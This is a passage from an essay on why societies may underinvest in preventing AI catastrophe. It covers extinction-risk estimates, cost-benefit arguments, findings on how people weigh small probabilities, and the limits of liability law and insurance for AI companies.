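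Estimates also depend heavily on who gives them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees of a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Growiec and Prettner list an estimate of 0.38 per cent from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

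People who accept the median researcher's estimate but ignore the danger from AI are not dismissing a low-probability risk in the ordinary sense. A 10 per cent chance spread over a decade is about 1 in 95 a year, roughly three times the yearly chance of a house fire that Leigh uses. Spread over a century, it is about 1 in 950 a year. The superforecasters' figure, which covers the years to 2100, is closer to 1 in 20,000 a year, which is a tail risk but still more than ten times as likely as the asteroid strike in Posner's example.

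### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, as an insurer would, and no theory from which to calculate the risk, as physicists do for asteroids. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, and a good record on elections or wars doesn't show that a forecaster can predict an event of a kind that has never happened. They argue that a government needs a better reason than this to restrict people's freedom.

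The spread of the estimates supports them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so an average of their answers may not reflect informed opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, as reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

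One reply is that a government has to act on some estimate of the risk. If it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were too small to matter, and that judgement is no better supported than the others. Shulman and Thornley add that the estimates need not be accurate, as long as the true risk is above some low value. This argument is strong for the cheapest measures. Even on the superforecasters' figure, which comes to about 0.05 per cent per decade, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it removed about 3 per cent of the risk. The argument is much weaker for spending 1 per cent of GDP, because that was a bad investment at a 1 per cent risk and a good one at 5 per cent.

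Narayanan and Kapoor might not oppose the cheaper measures. They object mainly to restrictions on AI development, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Tests for dangerous behaviour may well qualify. A long halt to AI development would not, because it would be worthwhile only if the risk were substantial.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Uncertainty about a probability can also be a reason to spend more. The economist Martin Weitzman argued this about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" is that, under certain conditions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to have slightly more in the future.

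An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to C^(−θ), where C is future consumption as a fraction of today's and θ measures aversion to risk. The amount society should pay for one more guaranteed unit in the future then depends on the average of C^(−θ) over all possible outcomes.

Suppose θ is 2, so that an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much each time consumption falls to a tenth. If each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the average, and the total is finite. But if each is only 10 times less likely, it adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total is infinite. A distribution whose probabilities decline this slowly has a fat tail. Weitzman showed that a fat tail arises naturally when people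 estimate how variable the future is from a limited number of past observations.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, responded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He showed that the theorem needs both a sufficiently fat tail and a value of extra consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition was absurd because society would have to give up most of its income to avoid a vanishingly small chance of total ruin, which people do not do to protect themselves from asteroids. Nordhaus also pointed out that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens.

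His last point has less force for AI if a loss of control would be sudden and irreversible. But the objection to unlimited value also applies to AI, since anyone can imagine a tiny chance that almost any technology will end humanity. Weitzman accepted that some limit was necessary and related it to the value of a statistical life. Jones set a limit from the start, as did Shulman and Thornley. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, which is finite. Neither calculation depends on the dismal theorem, so Nordhaus's criticism of it does not weaken them.

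### How much risk does a dollar remove?

To estimate the effect of spending on risk, Shulman and Thornley rely on a thought experiment, Jones assumes a wide range of values, and Gan works backwards from a judgement about a pause. None of them could use a measurement, because nobody has observed how the chance of an AI catastrophe changes when a laboratory hires another hundred safety researchers. Some projects might even increase the risk, since safety research can also make models more capable.

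Jones responds to this uncertainty by averaging over many possibilities. In a third of his runs the best amount to spend is zero, but in others the benefits are so large that the average remains high. This approach is reasonable as long as the range of possibilities is. Jones treats every level of effectiveness, from no effect to near-complete success, as equally likely, and someone who thought that most safety research achieved nothing would get a much lower average.

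A government can decide how much to spend in stages. It can pay for several kinds of research, see which of them detect or prevent dangerous behaviour in current models, and expand those. The early spending then provides information as well as protection. For example, if a $1 billion programme showed that interpretability research did not work, a later government could avoid spending $50 billion on it. But methods that succeed on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, so this approach would not remove all the uncertainty.

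### Could the field use the money?

One per cent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year, which would pay for 280,000 safety researchers at $1 million each, including computing power. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. The number has certainly grown, but no one could find and train hundreds of thousands of competent researchers in a few years, and a sudden large increase in funding would probably pay for a lot of poor work.

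Some of the money could buy chips, which are quicker to obtain than experienced people, though returns diminish here too. In Gan's model, doubling the compute for safety research makes researchers learn only about a fifth faster. That figure is an assumption, but few people would expect them to learn twice as fast.

This is a good objection to spending $280 billion a year on research, but research is only one kind of spending. In Jones's Covid comparison, the 4 per cent of GDP was mostly the value of the activity people gave up, not money for doctors or epidemiologists. Similarly, a company that delays a profitable model for three months to finish testing it is giving up revenue for safety, even if it doesn't hire anyone. A society could bear large costs of this kind long before it had trained enough researchers. The objection is also weak against a smaller increase. OpenAI expanded its safety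 work quickly in 2026, partly by moving researchers from other areas.

### What would delay cost?

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. Jones examined this trade-off in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in which AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that people might reasonably accept quite a large risk if AI also reduced mortality. For example, suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, and AI would either kill her at once or extend this to 80. If she cares only about her expected years of life, she should accept any risk of death below 50 per cent.

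If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the answer depends on how much people value becoming very rich. Growiec and Prettner compare a future with AI-driven growth of 30 per cent a year with one that has ordinary growth and no extinction risk. If extra wealth loses value slowly as people get richer (a θ of 1), their planner accepts up to a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If it loses value faster (a θ of 1.5, which they consider more realistic), the planner accepts no more than 0.28 per cent. Studying AI can't settle which θ is right, because θ describes how people value wealth.

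These results are about whether to develop AI at all. Jones (2025) takes its development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In that case, a wonderful future is a reason to spend more, because there is more to lose. Safety spending also doesn't have to delay progress. In Gan's model, new capabilities arrive on their original dates if the extra safety compute comes from customers, but progress slows if it comes from capability research.

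The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a larger safety budget. Even so, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But a patient whom a future AI-designed drug might save would lose more from a pause than most of those researchers would, and anyone who counts the deaths AI might cause should also count the deaths it might prevent.

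## Do people give too little weight to small chances of disaster?

In a cost-benefit calculation, a 1 per cent chance of a loss counts for a hundredth of the loss, but people do not weigh chances proportionally. Posner thought they tend to dismiss small chances, which would explain neglect without blaming any institution. However, psychologists have found that people give small chances too much weight in some experiments and too little in others.

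### Reading about a risk and living with it

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. Participants read each gamble's outcomes and probabilities, then chose once without seeing what happened. When the choice was between a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and a certain gain of 5 pounds, 72 per cent took the gamble. When the same sums were losses, 83 per cent preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. The two options were worth the same on average, so most people acted as if 1 in 1,000 were a larger chance than it is, much as buyers of lottery tickets and insurance do.

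In prospect theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to choices about losses:

w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

People give a 1 per cent chance a weight of about 4 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance a weight of about 11 per cent. If they treated AI catastrophe this way, they would want more protection than the expected loss justifies.

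Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found the opposite when people had to discover the odds for themselves (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, 2004). Half of their 100 students read descriptions of the gambles. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew an outcome from a hidden gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

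In the problem most like a disaster, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points. Among the students who read the description, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who clicked. The students who clicked gave the rare outcome less weight in all six problems, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

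One reason was that the students stopped clicking early, after a median of 15 draws per problem. As a result, 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had drawn the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

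Critics replied that these students might have correctly weighed the odds they had seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that small samples don't fully explain why people underweight rare events. Telling people the odds should help if they neglect a danger only because they haven't experienced it, but it may not if they also underweight odds they know.

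People judging the risk of an AI catastrophe resemble a student in the second design who has drawn only zeros, since each year without a catastrophe is another zero. But they also read warnings and estimates, as in Kahneman and Tversky's design, so the closest match may be an experiment that combines the two. Ido Erev, one of Hertwig's co-authors, has described work in which people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, knowing the odds. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results they favoured the gamble. Warnings about AI could lose their force in the same way. The comparison is loose, though, because the experiments used small sums in repeated games, and Hertwig and colleagues counted any chance of up to 20 per cent as rare.

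### Four ways of misjudging a danger

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates it by asking whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people the same question about five letters, including R. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people thought most of them were more common in first place, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Availability should make an AI catastrophe seem unlikely, because nobody can recall one, but films about murderous robots supply vivid examples and could have the opposite effect.

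The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for a different mistake, in which people with strong feelings about an outcome give little thought to its odds. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so making the shock 99 times as likely raised the payment by less than half. Probability neglect usually leads to overreaction, since people respond to a frightening 1 per cent chance almost as strongly as to a near-certainty. It can explain inaction on AI only among people who have little feeling about it.

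People can be just as insensitive to the number of victims. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in waste-oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Economists have disputed this result, partly because the survey also described the deaths as "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent" of the bird population, which made the three cases sound alike.

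People tend to value saving a given number of lives less when more people are at risk, a habit the psychologist Paul Slovic has called numbing. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, people decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000, about eleven times as many, when it killed 290,000. People would badly undervalue measures against a disaster that threatened billions if they also judged each measure by the share of the problem it would solve.

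The fourth mistake is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The economist Howard Kunreuther surveyed about 3,000 American homeowners in the 1970s and found that many in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, even though the government subsidised it heavily. Some seemed to think a flood was too unlikely to be worth considering. In a later laboratory study, Gary McClelland and colleagues had people bid for insurance. When the loss was unlikely, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss. Kahneman and Tversky had noted that people either ignore or overweight very unlikely events. An average can therefore hide two groups who make opposite mistakes.

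Some people who ignore a small risk take it seriously when it is stated over a longer period. A house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has a 22 per cent chance of at least one flood in 25 years. In 1978, Slovic and colleagues told some drivers their risk of a fatal accident per trip, about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others their risk over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100. Ten per cent of the first group said they would wear seat belts, compared with 39 per cent of the second. This approach helps less with AI, because most published estimates already cover a decade or a century.

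### Is extinction worse than losing 80 per cent of humanity?

Even people who judge the odds well may not think extinction is as bad as philosophers such as Derek Parfit do. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a thought experiment adapted from Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the latter regarded extinction as uniquely bad. Parfit also chose it, because only extinction removes the whole future.

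Most British participants disagreed with him. Schubert and colleagues then varied the question. One group considered zebras instead of people. Another considered a catastrophe that killed nobody but left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children. A third read a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller disaster and have a long future. A fourth read that the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

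| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who regarded extinction as uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. Source: Schubert and colleagues.*

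The US and student samples were the researchers' own replications, and the pattern held except for sterility in the US sample, where the increase was too small to rule out chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and don't think about the long term unless prompted. The reminder supports this, since it more than doubled the share in both countries.

But the majority's answer may not be a mistake. In a world of 8 billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills 1.6 billion more. For someone who counts only deaths, the first difference is four times as large as the second. The version with a wonderful future also adds an assumption that anyone who expects a mediocre future could reasonably reject.

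These judgments therefore help to explain why people fall short of Bostrom's standard, which depends on the number of future lives. They don't explain any shortfall against the benchmarks from Jones or from Shulman and Thornley, which count only people alive today. In Schubert and colleagues' first study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad, and participants tended to rate preventing it as a higher funding priority than education or health care.

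### How people rank extinction against other problems

People give reducing extinction risk a lower priority when they have to rank it against other issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report surveys and experiments from 2022 to 2024. When they asked 185 Americans about extinction by itself, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When 251 others ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

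Participants ranked preventing extinction low even though they did not think extinction was nearly impossible. The median American put the chance of it happening within a century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. But when asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become the top priority, the median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China.

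Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that bar. In one experiment, some people first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, to help them see how much larger extinction would be. Their median bar for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, but they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as education and health care than the control group did. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply a loss by its probability. Their priorities and their bar were about the same as the control group's, but their median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5 per cent compared with 12.

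These results count against the idea that people neglect extinction because they can't do the arithmetic. But a short online lesson is a weak test, and people may also have doubted that money would achieve much. In the first survey, 92 per cent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but that answer gives little indication of how large a reduction they thought possible.

The same survey suggests that people make a simpler mistake, overestimating how much society already spends on preventing extinction. The median American thought that 2 per cent of global income goes to reducing the risk, and that 11 per cent should. Two per cent is more than $2 trillion a year, about 3,000 times Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute. The question covered every cause of extinction, and people were guessing. Still, someone who believes that society already spends trillions has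 less reason to complain.

The 5 per cent figure may not be a firm belief either. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, surveyed 912 college graduates, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was also 5 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked for their estimate as a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million. People who say 5 per cent but act as if the risk were negligible may never have had a settled estimate, rather than having one and giving it too little weight.

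There is less evidence about AI in particular. The same graduates gave a median of 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI, before the change of format. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. That could be a sign of neglect, but it would also be a sensible response to harms that are far more certain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Ignorance may make people complacent, but people who are already worried may also read more about safety.

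### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016) gives three reasons why societies neglect rare, extreme risks. The first is unavailability, meaning that people have no memories of a disaster that has not happened. The second is mass numbing, meaning that concern does not keep up with the number of victims. The third is a failure of incentives that he calls underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit or a penalty does little to discourage someone from causing a disaster that might leave no victims to sue and no court to hear them.

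The "tragedy of the uncommons" is named after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a resource they share. Each fisherman gains from a larger catch, but everyone suffers when there are fewer fish. The catch shrinks year by year, though, so a fishing village can see the problem and agree on quotas before the fish are gone. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, describes how societies overcome such tragedies by learning from experience to act together. With a rare catastrophe, people may not get the chance to learn until it is too late. Wiener therefore thinks the best argument for precaution is the inability to learn from experience, not uncertainty as such.

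AI fits this account only in part. A sudden loss of control would allow no second attempt, but current systems already fail in smaller ways. Researchers can learn from those failures if larger ones would resemble them. Competition between AI companies also looks more like overfishing, because each company gains from moving fast while everyone shares the danger. Wiener adds that precautions need careful analysis because they can create other catastrophic risks. For example, a ban that stopped only the most careful developers would leave the technology to less careful ones.

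Wiener also argues that the public usually worries more than experts about dangers it has seen, such as plane crashes, but that experts worry more about disasters without precedent. The surveys support him only weakly. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 6 per cent among 80 specialists in such risks and 5 per cent among the public. For extinction caused by AI, it was 3 per cent among experts and 2 per cent among the graduates. The gap would be enormous if the public's "1-in-X" answers reflected its true beliefs.

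People may also have a rational reason to ignore experts. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models a group whose members all contribute to a shared harm, such as pollution. An expert who cares only about the group's welfare knows more than the members about the damage but can't prove it. Each member would choose to pollute more than is good for the group, so the expert has a motive to exaggerate, and the members know this. When the group is large, they ignore the expert altogether and rely on their existing beliefs, even though nobody in the model misjudges a probability. If this happens with AI, evidence that outsiders can check would help more than better explanations of the risk, which would achieve little.

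### Is it ever rational to ignore a small probability?

Some philosophers think people are right to ignore extremely small chances. Their best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named and Bostrom developed. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which holds $10, and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to repay you many times over. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance he is telling the truth. He then promises a benefit worth more than $10 trillion to you. If you always choose the option with the highest expected value, you must hand over the wallet.

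Some arguments about existential risk multiply a tiny probability by a huge number of lives. If 10^16 people might live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. This reasoning could justify an expensive project that has almost no chance of making a difference.

Ignoring very small probabilities would block both arguments. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational person may treat outcomes as impossible if their probability falls below some small value. He was partly responding to the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before but pays twice as much, so each adds $1 to the expected value, which is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to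 play. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. This removes every outcome after the thirteenth toss and leaves the game worth $13.

In 2019, Bradley Monton defended ignoring probabilities below a cut-off, partly because people live only once. Expected value is a good guide for a casino, which takes the same bet millions of times and can rely on the average. But a person who spends a lifetime pursuing one-in-a-trillion chances will almost certainly gain nothing. Monton put the cut-off at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

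One objection to ignoring chances below a threshold is that the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flood is above Buffon's threshold, but it consists of many more specific chances, such as a flood on a particular day with the water at a particular height, and each of these may fall below it. Someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole flood. Repetition causes a similar problem, as Yoaav Isaacs pointed out in reply to Smith. If a million factories each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal explosion, there will be one such explosion on average.

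Rejecting cut-offs also creates a problem. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of gambles in which each step slightly lowers the chance of winning but makes the prize vastly larger. Each step looks like an improvement, yet together they lead from a near-certain good outcome to a tiny chance of an astronomically good one. Anyone who dislikes that result must either refuse a step, despite its much larger prize and almost unchanged odds, or give up the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be, as Nordhaus and Weitzman discussed for climate change, means refusing a step.

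There is also a practical difficulty. A cut-off is useful only if people know that the real probability lies below it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the problem Bostrom raised, that the analysis itself may contain a hidden flaw. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

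Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their argument contains a flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the total chance of disaster is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than they calculated. Ord and colleagues used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

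### When the probability is several per cent

None of this justifies ignoring the risk from AI if one accepts the common estimates. A 5 per cent chance is 500 times Buffon's threshold and vastly higher than Monton's. By the same formula, even someone who strongly doubts the case for AI catastrophe can arrive at 5 per cent. If they think the whole case is 90 per cent likely to be mistaken, which would mean there is no danger, and give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if it is sound, the overall chance is still 5 per cent.

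The superforecasters' estimate for AI is lower, at 0.38 per cent by 2100. That is 38 times Buffon's threshold, but it averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the threshold. A defender of the threshold would have to explain why a government should consider the risk one year at a time when a safety institute or a treaty can last for decades.

Critics could instead object, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the estimates may be no more than guesses. This is a stronger objection than saying the probability is too low to matter, but it is hard to make both. Anyone who ignores AI risk because its probability is below a threshold is claiming to know that probability well enough to place it there.

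Even if a disaster is likely, one person's chance of preventing it might fall below a cut-off. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 1 in 65,000. A $1,000 donation with a proportional effect would lower it by about 1 in 650 billion, and a donor could reasonably prefer to buy mosquito nets, which prevent malaria. The donor could ignore so small a chance under Buffon's threshold, though not under Monton's. But if every donor applied Buffon's threshold, the $10 billion would never be raised, even if they all wanted the risk reduced and were willing to pay their share.

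## Why do liability and insurance not make companies pay for the worst outcomes?

A company that builds an AI system has far more control over the risk of disaster than a donor with $1,000 to give. If the law makes the company pay for any harm its system causes, preventing harm saves it money, even if nobody there cares about the victims.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm. A company that would have to pay for all of that harm will run the test. It will keep adding precautions until the next dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, which is also where society would want it to stop. Parson's formula for the best amount to spend uses the same rule. But the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that liability does not produce this result when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause.

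### A $1 trillion company and a $10 trillion loss

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything a court orders it to pay. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person would be exactly as careful as if the harm were $30,000, because they would lose everything they have either way.

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A $5 billion measure that removed the risk would save society $10 billion on average, but would save the company only $1 billion. A company that cared only about money would not buy it, even if it knew the exact probability and had owners who valued future profits as much as present ones.

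A company that faces a tenth of the loss would still buy some cheaper precautions. It would stop spending once another dollar saved it only a dollar of expected loss, even though that dollar would prevent ten dollars of expected loss to society. In Parson's formula, with *a* equal to 1, the best amount to spend is proportional to the square root of the loss, so the company would spend slightly less than a third of what is best for society.

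Even $1 trillion may overstate what the company could lose in court. Much of an AI company's value lies in its staff and expected profits, and a disaster could wipe out that value before any judge ruled. Shareholders would lose that money whether or not anyone sued.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a safety measure costs $800 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, where the company pays however careful it was, the measure lowers its expected loss from $1 billion to $500 million, so the company would spend $800 million to save $500 million. Under negligence, if courts treat the measure as reasonable care, taking it lowers the expected loss to zero. But this works only if courts know which precautions to demand, and they tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry.

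Evidence from other industries suggests that the judgment-proof problem is real. Judson Boomhower studied a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers cut their output and did less environmental damage, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

AI companies are much richer than small oil producers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover, but that many start-ups could not. He also doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He therefore gave more weight to other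 causes, such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. His view is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, but no company could pay for a $10 trillion one.

Wiener pointed out that extinction would leave nobody to sue. A company's managers would still want to avoid it because they would die too, but they would have no financial reason to take the other 8 billion deaths into account. Even after a smaller catastrophe, the company might be unable to pay most of the damages. If all Americans died, the loss would be $3.3 quadrillion, and a $1 trillion company could pay only 0.03 per cent of it.

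### What the law says in the United States and Europe

In the United States, victims of AI harm rely mostly on state tort law, which lets people sue for injuries. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024) that a victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not count not building the system as one. Courts could instead apply strict liability, which does not require the victim to identify such a precaution, as they already do for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

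Judges have only begun to decide how the older rules apply to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the parties later agreed to settle. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. It may give AI companies less protection because their models help produce the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in the Wall Street Journal article *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, syndicated in Hindustan Times.

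Recent state laws on advanced AI mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law gives victims of a catastrophe a new right to compensation.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Member states and the European Parliament did not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Victims who want to prove fault must therefore rely on national laws, which vary.

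The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. The directive also stops member states from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. However, producers can generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which could matter a lot for a technology that its own makers do not fully understand. Even without a cap, a company that has run out of money cannot pay damages.

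### Why insurers avoid these risks

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance. In the example, a fair premium for $10 trillion of cover would be $10 billion, and $9 billion of that would go towards harm that the company would never have to pay for if it were uninsured.

Insurers also have good reason not to sell such cover. An insurer with 10,000 houses, each with a 1-in-300 chance of burning down in a year, can expect about 33 fires a year and will nearly always see between 20 and 45. The total is predictable because one fire rarely causes another far away. But if 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, one fault could produce 10,000 claims in a week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. They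 could not absorb 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

The insurance industry also has too little money to cover the worst outcomes. Trout estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion beyond their expected obligations. A $10 trillion loss would be about nine times that amount.

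The third difficulty is that insurers lack past losses from which to calculate a price. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. They paid out $32.5 billion for the attacks, and the price of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers have done better with rare disasters that they studied in advance. In 1981, researchers calculated from nuclear plants' premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The estimate in an earlier government-commissioned study was once in 20,000 years, but a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

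Insurers began to limit their exposure to AI in 2025. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Berkley's exclusion is especially broad and applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms most American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering more for AI agents.

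The industry is divided over these exclusions. Hindustan Times reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called them a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposed them. Leading cyber insurers have added wording that explicitly covers AI, though often with low limits. A business with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The law firm Jones Day points out in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that ordinary policies still cover many AI losses.

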